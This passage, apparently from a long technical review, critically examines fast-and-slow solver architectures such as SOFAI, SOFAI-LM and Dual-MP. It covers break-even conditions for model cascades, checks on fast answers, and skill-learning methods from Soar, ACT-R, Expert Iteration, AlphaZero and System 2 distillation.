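SOFAI earned the highest reward and took less than a third of the slow solver's time. Surprisingly, combining a poor solver with a better one earned more than the better one alone. The paper attributes this to how the module chooses between the solvers. Another possible reason is that the slow solver's choices vary as its attention shifts, while the fast solver can look back at those choices and repeat the ones that turned out best.

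The results for the other versions of the fast solver show how SOFAI performed when that solver was better or worse. The slow solver's average was −208.07 throughout.

| Random moves by the fast solver | Fast solver alone: reward | SOFAI: reward | SOFAI: time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −3,244.77 | −213.22 | 206.91 |
| 75% | −1,280.35 | −179.07 | 147.82 |
| 50% | −721.18 | −146.21 | 110.34 |
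| 25% | −452.64 | −121.50 | 69.55 |
| 0% | −621.68 | −156.37 | 99.61 |

Even with a fast solver that only guessed, SOFAI came close to the slow solver's reward, which the researchers describe as adaptability. The solver with no randomness did worse than the one with 25 percent randomness because it could get stuck repeating the same moves. Fabiano and colleagues write that SOFAI beat both solvers on length, reward and time, but they give figures only for the version without randomness. In those figures, the slow solver's paths were shorter than SOFAI's, at 11.47 moves against 16.31, and the fast solver took less time.

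The balance between the solvers also changed with experience. With no randomness in the fast solver, SOFAI relied on the slow solver at first, then alternated between the two, and used the fast solver for most moves after about 150 paths. With 25 percent randomness, SOFAI shifted to the fast solver almost immediately. With a completely random fast solver, it never shifted, and it used the slow solver even more after about 250 paths. The researchers call the shift from slow to fast solving skill learning.

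In a test of "cognitive control," again with 25 percent randomness, SOFAI broke an average of 1.75 rules per path when its risk aversion was set to 0 and 0.94 when it was set to 1. Its use of the slow solver rose from 22 to 34 percent of moves.

### How much do these results show?

The rewards vary widely from path to path. At 25 percent randomness, their standard deviation was 191 for SOFAI and 437 for the slow solver, while the average rewards differed by 87. Some of this variation comes from the grids. For example, if a grid penalises all three ways of moving right, a program cannot reach a goal on that side without being heavily penalised. Averages over 5,000 paths can be precise despite this variation, but these paths come from only ten grids, and paths in the same grid have a lot in common. The paper reports no statistical test and no results for individual grids, so readers cannot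 tell whether SOFAI did better in most grids or much better in a few.

An appendix to the same paper gives further reason for caution. There the researchers varied the tolerance in step 2 and switched reflection on and off, in grids with three or four penalised directions. These are the average rewards with the usual tolerance and 25 percent randomness:

| Penalised directions | Slow solver alone | SOFAI without reflection | SOFAI with reflection |
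|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −40.26 | −104.10 | −94.00 |
| 4 | −157.71 | −210.63 | −195.66 |

Across the appendix's 60 combinations of settings, SOFAI earned a higher average reward than the slow solver alone only once, by less than two points. It was usually faster, taking 27 milliseconds to the slow solver's 63 in the first row without reflection, so in these runs it gained speed by using worse paths.

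SOFAI did well in the one exception, which had three penalised directions, no randomness in the fast solver and no reflection. It earned −38.42 against the slow solver's −40.26 and took about a fifth of the time. When the fast solver is good enough, combining the two solvers can match the slow solver alone in much less time.

The paper says that reflection improved performance on every measure, but in this same case reflection lowered the reward to −44.29. It also generally made SOFAI slower, as one would expect, since it encourages use of the slow solver.

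Risk aversion probably explains much of the difference between the main experiment and the appendix. SOFAI's figures in the main comparison are identical to those from the run with risk aversion set to 1, so the main comparison must have used that setting. With risk aversion at 0, SOFAI earned −201.44, hardly better than the slow solver. The appendix does not state its setting, but its results with four penalised directions are close to those of the run at 0. If the appendix used 0, SOFAI's clear advantage in reward depended on the researchers setting risk aversion to its maximum.

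That choice also changes what the main experiment tested. Trust can never be higher than 1, so no move passes step 2 when risk aversion is 1. Every move went on to the more careful steps, so the quick first check, which the researchers compare to people's unconscious monitoring, had no part in the best result.

In the two experiments with four penalised directions, the slow solver averaged −208.07 and −157.71, although its design had not changed. This 50-point difference is more than half of SOFAI's lead in the main comparison.

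A more basic question is whether the grid needs two solvers. The slow solver already has good estimates of the value of every move, and a program could take the move with the highest estimate. In 2022, Ganapini and colleagues compared SOFAI with reinforcement learning programs that had similar knowledge but no division into fast and slow, and found them comparable in path length, reward and time. These baselines come close to testing whether the division helps, but the 2025 paper does not include them.

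The task is also very small. The 2022 grid had 81 cells, and a program that makes hundreds of trips between the same two points will visit the useful ones many times, so looking up what worked before is an unusually good strategy. *The Role of Metacognition* acknowledges that the method, as it then stood, assumed enough experience of "exactly the same problem". Only other experiments can show whether SOFAI does better than its separate solvers on larger problems, such as planning, robot motion and tasks for language models.

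### Are skill learning and cognitive control findings?

The researchers present skill learning and cognitive control as human-like behaviours that emerge from SOFAI, though much of this behaviour follows from the system's rules. The fast solver looks up past moves, and the learning step adds the slow solver's moves to that record. As the record improves, so do the fast solver's proposals, which leaves less to gain from the slow solver at the final test. Ganapini and colleagues report that the fast solver did far worse on its own because it had no access to the slow solver's experience.

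Their 2022 version made the shift more explicit. The module could not accept a fast solver's move at the first check until the system had acted in that cell more than 200 times. The fast solver began making most of the moves after about 450 of 1,000 paths, and a rule like this would delay that change however good the fast solver's proposals were.

The rules did not guarantee that SOFAI would switch to the fast solver within 500 paths, or that rewards would hold up once it had. The completely random fast solver is a useful control because it cannot benefit from the record. When paired with it, SOFAI kept using the slow solver. This shows that the module responds to the quality of the proposals rather than switching after a fixed amount of practice, which is reasonable evidence that the arbitration works as its designers intended.

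Calling it skill learning is harder to justify, because SOFAI's record consists of moves that worked in particular cells of one grid. Someone who has learned to read can read a new page, but the researchers did not test whether practice in one grid helped SOFAI in another.

The case for cognitive control is weaker. The paper defines it as the ability to recognise a high-risk situation and act more carefully as a result. In the experiment, the researchers supplied the recognition by setting risk aversion to 1. This setting sent every move to the final test and gave penalties for violations more weight there, so fewer violations were to be expected. The experiment does show how large the effect was, with violations falling by almost half. To show cognitive control in the paper's own sense, SOFAI would have to learn from experience which grids, or parts of a grid, are dangerous and become more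 cautious there on its own.

The 2022 paper also claimed that SOFAI's paths were human-like, but no people took part in the experiment. The experiment used MDFT's paths as the standard for human behaviour, and SOFAI's paths were closer to them than the fast solver's were. MDFT was also SOFAI's slow solver, so some resemblance was certain.

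## When does a fast-and-slow pair beat either solver alone?

Researchers have also tested SOFAI's arrangement on problems harder than the grid, in planning, language-model tasks and robot motion. Whether it helps on these problems depends largely on how long each solver takes and how often the fast one is right.

### The break-even point

Suppose the fast solver takes c1 seconds on average, including the time to check its answer, and the slow solver takes c2. The pair accepts the fast answer with probability p. It always pays for the fast solver, and pays for the slow one only after rejecting the fast answer, so its average time is

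c1 + (1 − p) × c2

The slow solver alone takes time c2, and the fast solver takes c1, so the pair is quicker only if p, the share of fast answers it accepts, is greater than c1/c2. If the fast solver takes 2 seconds and the slow one 20, the pair saves time if it accepts more than a tenth of the fast answers. If the slow solver takes only 1 second, the pair cannot save time even when the fast solver is always right.

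Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, derive this condition for cheap and expensive language models, using prices instead of times. *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference* (2026) states it as a limit on the share of problems passed to the expensive model, which must stay below 1 − c1/c2.

The formula assumes that the slow solver takes as long on the rejected problems as on the rest. Usually it takes longer, because the problems the fast solver fails on tend to be hard. Suppose the slow solver needs 2 seconds for each problem in the easy half and 38 for each in the hard half, an average of 20. Adding a fast solver that takes 2 seconds and solves only the easy half raises the average to 2 + 0.5 × 38 = 21 seconds, because the slow solver now gets only hard problems. The formula would give 2 + 0.5 × 20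 = 12 seconds. A pair saves only the time the slow solver would have spent on the problems it no longer gets, so the pair is faster exactly when c1 is less than p times the slow solver's average time on those problems.

Similarly, a pair can be more accurate than its slow solver only if the fast one solves some problems that the slow one misses. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine two solvers that are each right half the time. Choosing between them at random still gives 50 percent. If a perfect check rejects the first solver's wrong answers and sends those problems to the second, the pair gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 percent, provided the second solver does as well on the rejected problems as on any others. Their next example drops that assumption. Half the problems are easy, and the fast solver solves exactly those. The slow solver solves all the easy problems and a fifth of the hard ones. The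 slow solver alone gets 60 percent, and so does the pair.

### Planning

In a planning problem, a program must find a sequence of actions, such as moving blocks between stacks, that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Fabiano and colleagues tested SOFAI on 100 problems from each of six standard planning domains, with a limit of 60 seconds per solver. The fast solver was Plansformer, a language model they had trained further on planning problems. They tried two established planning programs as the slow solver. Fast Downward, as they set it up, looks for the shortest plan. LPG uses local search, which is quick but often finds a longer plan than necessary.

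The metacognitive module had an easier job here than on the grid. It simulated Plansformer's plan step by step and accepted it only if it reached every goal. Otherwise it called the slow planner, unless similar past problems suggested that the planner would run out of time. These are the averages over the six domains:

| | Time (seconds) | Valid plans | Shortest plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer alone | 2.21 | 70.8% | 68.0% |
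| Fast Downward alone | 17.07 | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| LPG alone | 0.66 | 100% | 45.5% |
| Plansformer with Fast Downward | 8.72 | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| Plansformer with LPG | 2.44 | 100% | 76.2% |

With Fast Downward as the slow solver, the pair breaks even if Plansformer produces a valid plan 13 percent of the time (2.21/17.07). It did so in 71 percent of cases, and the pair halved the average time. All of the saving came from two domains. In the other four, Fast Downward alone solved every problem in about a tenth of a second, while the pair took about two seconds because it always ran Plansformer first.

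The pair solved more problems than either solver alone in only one of the two hard domains. In Blocksworld, the block-stacking domain, the pair solved 83 problems, Plansformer alone 68, and Fast Downward alone 51, so the two solvers succeeded on partly different problems. In Briefcaseworld, the pair and Plansformer alone each solved 23, and Fast Downward alone solved 6. The pair took less than half of Fast Downward's time there, probably because the module often predicted that the planner would fail and did not call it.

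Pairing LPG with Plansformer could not have saved time at any acceptance rate, because LPG is the faster of the two. The pair took almost four times as long as LPG alone, an extra 1.8 seconds, but it produced shorter plans because 96 percent of Plansformer's valid plans were also the shortest possible. LPG alone is the better choice for a user who wants any valid plan, but two more seconds of computing may be worthwhile for a robot that has to carry out the plan, since it would make fewer movements.

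The check covered only validity, so the module accepted some plans from Plansformer that worked but were longer than necessary. As a result, the pair found the shortest plan for only 97% of problems in Ferry and Gripper, while Fast Downward alone always found it.

The published averages suggest that two conventional planners would probably have done slightly better than Plansformer with LPG, the pair modelled on fast and slow thinking. This alternative, which Fabiano and colleagues did not test, would run Fast Downward for at most two seconds and then turn to LPG. Fast Downward would find the shortest plan for nearly all of the 400 problems in the four easy domains. In the other two domains, the program would find at least as many shortest plans as LPG alone, which found 57 and 9. The total is about 466 out of 600, or 78 percent, with a valid plan for every problem and an average time below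 0.9 seconds. Plansformer with LPG found 457 shortest plans and averaged 2.44 seconds a problem.

An earlier experiment by the group shows that a pair can be slower than the slow solver alone even when the fast solver's plans are nearly always accepted. In *Fast and Slow Planning*, Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues (2023) gave 700 Blocksworld problems to Plansformer and Fast Downward on a laptop processor. The pair accepted any Plansformer plan that reached at least half the goals, and used 626 of them. It averaged 18.7 seconds, against 12.3 for Fast Downward alone. Those figures imply that the accepted plans took almost 14 seconds each. The pair solved 671 problems to Fast Downward's 586, when reaching half the goals counted as a solution.

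The same study included epistemic planning, where the goals concern what people know. In one puzzle, an agent has to find out which side of a coin faces up while others remain ignorant. These problems are very slow to solve by search. With a limit of 90 seconds per problem, the slow planner alone solved 149 of 240 and took 42.7 seconds on average. When the fast solver proposed the plan from the most similar past problem, the pair solved 222 and averaged 14.5 seconds. In a control, the fast solver picked a past plan at random, and the pair solved 181 and averaged 27.8 seconds. Choosing a similar plan therefore helped, but random plans were enough for 32 of the 73 additional solutions.

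Plansformer is a small, old model, and *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) describes far stronger ones. Replacing Plansformer with one of these would raise p, and probably c1 too, since larger models cost more to run.

### Language models with a feedback loop

*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes SOFAI-LM, a version of SOFAI in which both solvers are language models. In the main experiments, the fast solver was IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 with its step-by-step thinking turned off. The slow solver was DeepSeek R1 8B, a reasoning model, which is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

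When the fast model's answer fails the check in SOFAI-LM, the module describes the errors and prompts the same model to try again, up to 15 times. It calls the reasoning model only if the attempts run out or the answers stop improving.

One of the two tasks was graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. The module listed every clashing pair and added a small solved example. The other task was to repair a program with a single planted bug. The module submitted each repair to LeetCode, a programming site that runs code against hidden tests, and passed back a test that the repair had failed, along with the expected output.

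| Problems solved | Reasoning model alone | SOFAI-LM |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging, Python | 37% | 70% |
| Debugging, C++ | 40% | 73% |
| Colouring, 25 points | 2% | 42% |

Khandelwal and colleagues credit the architecture, but SOFAI-LM had up to 15 attempts, an exact check on each, and details of what was wrong. The paper does not describe giving the reasoning model the same help when it worked alone. In debugging, SOFAI-LM could also keep trying until it passed the tests that determined its score. Programmers repairing real code seldom have a complete set of tests with the right outputs.

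Repeated attempts help a lot when a check is available. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 79 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of solving it at least once in 15 independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The gain is therefore smaller, but still large enough that an experimenter should measure it separately.

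*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023) tested GPT-4 on graph colouring and found that taking several guesses and keeping any that passed an exact checker worked about as well as giving the model several kinds of feedback. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested code models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters over eight rounds. Starting afresh each time gave the best results for the two smaller models and was statistically level with the best alternative for the largest. Real test results were no better than a placebo, and the two smaller models did 6 to 7 percentage points worse when the prompt contained their own failed program.

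Feedback may help in other settings. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) cites one study in which the content of feedback helped a model repair an answer, but the study did not establish that repair beats a fresh attempt. These results make it likely that much of SOFAI-LM's advantage came from checking answers and retrying, though the tasks and models differ. A fair test would give the reasoning model the same checker and total time as SOFAI-LM.

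When Khandelwal and colleagues used Granite for both roles, with thinking off in the fast solver and on in the slow one, SOFAI-LM solved more than twice as many debugging problems as Granite with thinking on. The advantage therefore does not depend on choosing a weak reasoning model from another company.

The slow solver seems to have contributed little to the colouring result. In a separate comparison of feedback formats, the best version of the loop solved 42 percent of the 25-point graphs, the same as the full system. This is unsurprising, since the reasoning model solves 2 percent by itself. A fallback is worth having when the slow solver is more reliable than the fast one, which is not the case with these models on this task.

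The researchers also tested what to give the reasoning model when the loop failed to find a solution. It did better with the history of failed attempts in debugging, but with only the original problem in colouring. Their explanation is that a bug needs a local repair, so a nearly correct program is a useful starting point, whereas correcting a colouring may mean changing all of it.

### Moving a robot

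Yan, Fabiano and Abate (2026), in *Dual Process Motion Planning*, ran a test that separates the effects of the two solvers much better. Their system, Dual-MP, steers a simulated robot around obstacles to a goal. The fast solver is a small neural network that chooses each movement from the robot's immediate surroundings. The researchers paired it with two slow solvers of very different cost:

- **MPC** (model predictive control) plans a stretch of the route ahead, chooses the best movements for it, and repeats this as the robot advances.
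- **CBF** (a control barrier function) adjusts each intended movement just enough to keep the robot clear of obstacles, without planning a route. It is much cheaper.

The module simulates the network's proposed path and accepts it only if the robot reaches the goal without a collision. Yan and colleagues used 500 test problems from each of six families, 3,000 in all. In the table, the slowest-tenth column gives the time that one problem in ten exceeded. Path quality is a score from 0 to 1 that combines length, smoothness and distance from obstacles, and it covers only successful runs.

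| | Success | Average time (ms) | Slowest tenth (ms) | Path quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 36.4% | 230 | 305 | 0.601 |
| CBF alone | 82.0% | 657 | 1,448 | 0.795 |
| MPC alone | 84.8% | 5,708 | 7,092 | 0.844 |
| Network with CBF | 84.1% | 983 | 2,279 | 0.734 |
| Network with MPC | 85.1% | 4,979 | 8,086 | 0.780 |
| Network with MPC, warm start | 83.6% | 5,008 | 8,161 | 0.782 |

Pairing the network with MPC, the slower solver, saved 729 milliseconds, while pairing it with CBF, the faster one, added 326. The break-even points would lead one to expect a better result with MPC, since the network needs to succeed on only 4 percent of problems to break even with MPC but on 35 percent with CBF. However, the simple formula underestimates the time both pairs took. In the MPC pair, the module accepted 28 percent of the network's paths, for which the formula gives 4,328 milliseconds,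 but the measured time was 4,979. In the CBF pair, it accepted 41 percent, for which the formula gives 619 milliseconds. That would be a small saving over CBF alone, but the experiment found a substantial loss.

The results by family explain much of the gap for MPC. The second column gives the share of problems that both versions of the MPC pair passed to the slow solver.

| Family | Passed to MPC | MPC alone (ms) | Network with MPC (ms) |
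|---|---|---|---|
| A few large obstacles | 27% | 3,439 | 1,473 |
| Many small obstacles | 30% | 3,688 | 1,670 |
| Traps with a dead end | 73% | 3,781 | 3,385 |
| Walls with gaps | 90% | 4,886 | 4,866 |
| Mazes | 92% | 6,140 | 5,988 |
| Long slalom | 95% | 12,316 | 12,490 |

The network mostly avoided the need for MPC on problems that MPC could solve in about 3.5 seconds. It hardly ever succeeded on the slalom, where a success would have saved 12 seconds. Hard problems also take up the time of both solvers, so the slowest tenth became slower even though the average improved. That slowdown may matter more than the average for a robot that has to act by a deadline.

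For CBF, hard cases are only part of the explanation. With large obstacles, CBF alone took 121 milliseconds and the network alone took 112. Running both on every problem should have taken at most 233, but the pair took 349. The network's step must have taken longer inside the pair than on its own, and the paper does not explain why. When the slow solver takes so little time, even a tenth of a second of overhead is enough to cancel the benefit of pairing.

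Both pairs succeeded slightly more often, solving about 11 more problems in 3,000 than MPC alone and about 65 more than CBF alone. Path quality fell in both because the module accepts any safe path that reaches the goal, even if it is longer or passes closer to obstacles than the slow solver's path would.

Yan and colleagues consider the network with MPC the best balance of success and time. The network with CBF had a success rate only one percentage point lower and took a fifth of the time, so users who need speed might well prefer it. A better option may be to drop the network and pair the two conventional solvers. CBF solved 98 percent of the slalom problems to MPC's 76 percent, but MPC was far better in the dead-end traps. A system that tried CBF first, checked the path, and passed failures to MPC would solve every problem that either solves, which is at least 88.4 percent overall. Applying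 the simple formula to each family of problems gives a time of about 1.6 seconds, though the real figure would probably be somewhat higher. The researchers suggest choosing among several slow planners as future work.

In the "warm start" version, MPC began its search from the network's path that the module had just rejected. This saved no time overall and lowered the success rate, sometimes because it led MPC towards the same dead end. SOFAI-LM's reasoning model had a similar problem with failed colourings.

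#### What the network learned from each teacher

The network can improve with practice, which would raise p. It first trained on 100 problems per family, solved by the slow solver it was paired with. During the test, the researchers retrained it after every 100 problems on the slow solver's corrections, including what the slow solver would have done from positions the network had reached. They measured its progress on 500 other problems per family that it never trained on.

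| Network's success rate alone | Taught by CBF: before | After | Taught by MPC: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few large obstacles | 80.4% | 90.0% | 54.2% | 72.4% |
| Many small obstacles | 72.8% | 85.2% | 58.2% | 70.8% |
| Traps with a dead end | 19.2% | 42.4% | 22.2% | 27.2% |
| Walls with gaps | 11.2% | 30.4% | 12.6% | 4.4% |
| Mazes | 21.2% | 24.2% | 7.0% | 4.2% |
| Long slalom | 13.0% | 24.8% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
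| Average | 36.3% | 49.5% | 25.8% | 30.3% |

The CBF-taught network improved in every family. The MPC-taught network improved mainly in open spaces and got worse at walls and mazes, although the quality of its successful paths rose more than the CBF-taught network's did. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to what each teacher demonstrates. CBF makes small corrections in response to nearby obstacles, which the network can see. MPC often moves to follow a route that the network cannot see, so copying its movements goes wrong after the first small deviation.

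Practice raised the acceptance rate most for the solver with the least time to save and least for the one that took nearly six seconds, which limits how much time the pair saves.

### How good does the check have to be?

All three systems could check the fast answer almost exactly, by simulating a plan, by looking for clashing colours or running tests, and by simulating a path. With an exact check and enough time to run both solvers, a pair solves at least as many problems as its slow solver alone, because every accepted answer is right and every other problem goes to the slow solver. This is why Dual-MP could use a network that failed on almost two thirds of problems without losing reliability. The network and the module need to resemble human intuition and metacognition only in the order in which they run.

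A weaker check removes the guarantee while making the pair look more efficient. Suppose a fast solver is right 70 percent of the time, and the check passes all of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. The pair then accepts 85 percent of the fast solver's answers, instead of the 70 percent a perfect check would accept, which reduces its average time. But 15 percent of its final answers are wrong, even if the slow solver never makes a mistake. Judging the pair only by its speed and acceptance rate would therefore favor the worse check.

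Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a small model that extracts the account number, date and total from an invoice. A program can easily confirm that all three are present and that the date is valid, but an invented account number would pass. They recommend measuring the error rate among accepted answers. Even Dual-MP's check is exact only because the experiment takes place entirely in simulation, and a real robot would have to rely on an imperfect map of its obstacles.

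Many questions put to language models have no such check, so the pair has to estimate whether an answer is right. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested this with eight language models and five benchmarks covering mathematics, factual questions and code. The estimates came from the probabilities that the cheaper model assigned to its own words, or from small predictors trained on its past successes. Pairs beat the best single model of the same cost by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points, so a pair can be worthwhile without an exact check.

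Booch and colleagues asked whether a machine needs two sets of capabilities or more. Bouchard found that two are usually enough for this kind of system. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points.

Simulated confidence scores helped explain why. When a score was accurate and reflected only whether the current model was right, adding a third model improved results on four of the five benchmarks. The gains disappeared when the score also reflected how hard the question was for every model, even though it separated right answers from wrong ones equally well. With such a score, many questions go to more expensive models that also get them wrong. A useful signal therefore has to identify which of the fast solver's failures the slow solver can correct.

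## How can slow reasoning be turned into fast skill?

A system that pairs a fast solver with a slow one saves more time when the fast solver succeeds more often, so engineers would like the fast solver to learn from the slow one. SOFAI does this by storing the slow solver's moves, and Dual-MP does it by retraining its network on the slow solver's corrections. People do something similar when practice makes a deliberate task automatic, and psychologists built computer models of that change long before either system existed.

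### Practice in Soar and ACT-R

Taatgen and Lee's *Production Compilation* starts from the psychologist Paul Fitts's three stages of skill learning: a cognitive stage, in which performance is slow and prone to error, an associative stage, and an autonomous stage, in which performance is fast and accurate. In 1982 the psychologist John Anderson explained these stages as a change in the kind of knowledge people use. Beginners recall and interpret facts about the task, such as a list of instructions, one at a time, while experts use procedures, which psychologists model as rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that".

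Soar acquires new rules by chunking. When its existing rules do not settle what to do next, Soar reaches an impasse and opens a separate workspace, called a substate, to work out an answer. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) gives the example of a robot that wants to reach another room and has no rule for choosing which adjacent room to enter next. In the substate, the robot simulates different moves until it finds a route. Soar then traces back through this reasoning to find which features of the original situation the result depended on. Those features become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. In similar situations later, the rule applies at once and no impasse arises.

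ACT-R uses production compilation, which merges two rules applied one after the other into a new rule. The new rule starts with a low priority, and the program has to create it many times before using it in place of the originals. Soar uses a new rule, called a chunk, after learning it once. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), researchers who wanted Soar to match human learning closely had to modify it so that it needed repetition too.

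The two mechanisms also differ in how general their rules are. Taatgen and Lee give the example of adding three numbers. A person recalls the sum of the first two, then the sum of that result and the third. Soar's chunking could compress these steps into one rule that adds any three numbers, which people generally cannot do even after extensive practice. ACT-R allows each rule only one retrieval from memory, so a merged rule has to contain the retrieved fact. After enough practice with 1, 2 and 3, ACT-R has a rule that gives the answer 6, but it has no such rule for 9, 3 and 4, which come up less often. On this theory, people automate the particular cases they meet often.

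### Expert Iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) presents a program that learns Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. The design is based on dual-process theory, for which the paper cites Kahneman and Evans. A human player's intuition picks out promising lines to analyse, and the analysis gradually improves the intuition. The program's algorithm, Expert Iteration, uses a neural network as the intuition and a tree search as the analysis.

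The search simulates thousands of games from the current position, spends more simulations on moves that have done well so far, and finally plays the move it has tried most. Training repeats four steps:

1. The network plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The search examines each position and records how it divided its simulations among the possible moves.
3. The network trains to predict those divisions from the position alone.
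4. The search uses the improved network to decide which moves to try first, and the cycle starts again.

The training objective for a position s is to minimise

loss = − sum over all moves a of [n(s,a)/n(s) × log p(a|s)]

Here n(s) is the number of simulations from position s, n(s,a) is the number that began with move a, and p(a|s) is the probability the network gives to that move. If the search ran 5,000 simulations on one move, 4,500 on another and 500 on a third, the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. A simpler objective would train the network to predict only the most-tried move, and would penalise it equally for choosing the second move or the third, though the search tried the second far more often. Anthony and colleagues trained a network on each objective. The two predicted the search's move about equally often, but the one trained on the full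 set of proportions played better by about 50 Elo rating points, which corresponds to winning about 57 percent of games.

In step 4, the search adds a bonus to its score for each move:

bonus = 100 × p(a|s) / (n(s,a) + 1)

The bonus matters most before the search has tried a move and shrinks as simulations accumulate, so the search can overrule a bad suggestion.

After training on 400,000 positions, the network, without any search, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. With the network added, the search won 97 percent of its games against the original version. Using the network halved the search's speed, but doubling the original search's simulations let it win only 56 percent of games against its former version, so the network improved play far more than spending the same time on extra simulations. After further training cycles, later networks playing without search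 beat earlier versions of the full search. The final program won 75 percent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a version of the leading Hex program, when each made 10,000 simulations per move, and 59 percent when MoHex made ten times as many.

### The same loop without the psychology

DeepMind developed the same loop independently for the game of Go, in a program called AlphaGo Zero. Anthony and colleagues published their first version after DeepMind had submitted its paper but before the paper appeared. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then generalised the program into AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from their rules alone. Its network starts with random settings and trains to minimise

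l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| l | the loss for one position |
| z | the result of the game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss |
| v | the network's prediction of that result from the position |
| π | the search's probabilities for the moves, based on how often it tried each one |
| p | the network's probabilities for the same moves |
| πᵀ log p | each entry of π times the logarithm of the matching entry of p, added together |
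| θ | the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts |
| ‖θ‖² | the sum of the squares of the parameters |
| c | a constant that sets how strongly to discourage large parameters, which helps prevent overfitting |

The second term is the Hex objective in a different notation. Suppose the network predicts 0.2 for a game that ends in a win, and gives two moves a probability of 0.5 each where the search gave them 0.7 and 0.3. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and the second is 0.69. Matching the search would lower the second term to its minimum, 0.61. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the same formula for AlphaGo Zero, in which z could only be 1 or −1.

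AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and lost none, although it searched 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues do not mention dual-process theory in explaining the design. They come closest when they call AlphaZero's selective search arguably more "human-like", an idea they credit to the mathematician Claude Shannon. They therefore found the algorithm without the theory that had helped another group find it.

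Neither program turns slow thinking entirely into fast thinking, since both still search when they play. Gulati, Soni and Rao (2020), in *Interleaving Fast and Slow Decision Making*, point out that experienced drivers also return to slow, careful decisions in difficult situations. They tested this idea on Pac-Man. A fast trained program won 10 percent of games and a tree search won 36 percent. A combination that searched only when a ghost was near won 44 percent and took less time than searching at every move. With the roles reversed, so that the fast program handled the ghosts and the search did the rest, the combination won 18 percent.

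### Teaching a language model to skip the steps

Language models usually do better on hard questions when they write out intermediate steps, but writing them takes time. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to keep the better answers without the steps. They cited psychological work on automaticity, with the example of a driver who at first has to think about the route to work and later follows it without thinking. Distillation usually means training one model to imitate a stronger one, but they trained Llama-2-70B-chat to imitate, without intermediate steps, the answers it gave with them.

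The model answered each practice question several times using a slow method. The researchers kept an answer only if most attempts agreed on it or, in one task, if it stayed the same when they reversed the order of the options. They then discarded the reasoning and trained the model to give the answer directly, without anyone having to supply correct answers. The consistency filter resembles a restriction in Soar, which does not form chunks from reasoning that might give a different result next time.

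| Task | Direct answers before | Slow method | Direct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Questions that include a misleading opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging two replies (agreement with people) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

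Distillation worked on four tasks and failed completely on mathematics. It reduced the number of tokens (words or parts of words) most for judging replies, where the trained model used 4 and the slow method used about 2,100.

The trained model could do better than its own slow method partly because the filter removed many wrong answers. Without the filter, it scored 87.5 percent on the last-letter task. Much of the gain on this task did not depend on slow reasoning, since training on the model's own filtered direct answers raised the score from 30 to 69.5 percent. The same training gave no improvement on the coin task, so the slow method was needed there. However, the trained model used about 50 tokens on average to answer the coin question, which needs only a yes or no, so its "direct" answers may have contained some reasoning.

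Only 57 percent of the practice answers in mathematics were right, which probably contributed to the failure. Yu and colleagues compared the failure to people's inability to do some tasks without deliberate thought. Research on multiplication suggests that the training method was also a cause.

### Long multiplication

People who have done long multiplication for years still work through it step by step. Language models trained only on questions and answers fail to learn it. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) instead trained a model with the steps included, then gradually removed them. For 12 × 34, the model first learned to write 48 + 360 before the answer, 408. The researchers then deleted the first symbol of the working and continued training, then deleted the next, until only the question and answer remained.

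With this method, GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, multiplied pairs of nine-digit numbers with 99 percent accuracy without writing out steps. When trained only on answers, it got none right. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ such problems and the model trained on 808,000 examples, so it must have learned a general procedure. In ACT-R's account of human practice, people can't do this and instead automate particular sums. What the model learned is closer to the general rule that Taatgen and Lee rejected as psychologically unrealistic.

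Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined what a smaller network learns from this training. If a₀ and b₀ are the last digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the digits before them, and so on, then each digit c of the product comes from

s_k = sum of a_i × b_j over all pairs with i + j = k

c_k = last digit of (s_k + the carry from the previous position)

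For 12 × 34, s₀ is 2 × 4 = 8. Next, s₁ is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. Finally, s₂ is 1 × 3 = 3, which becomes 4 with the carry. The answer is 408.

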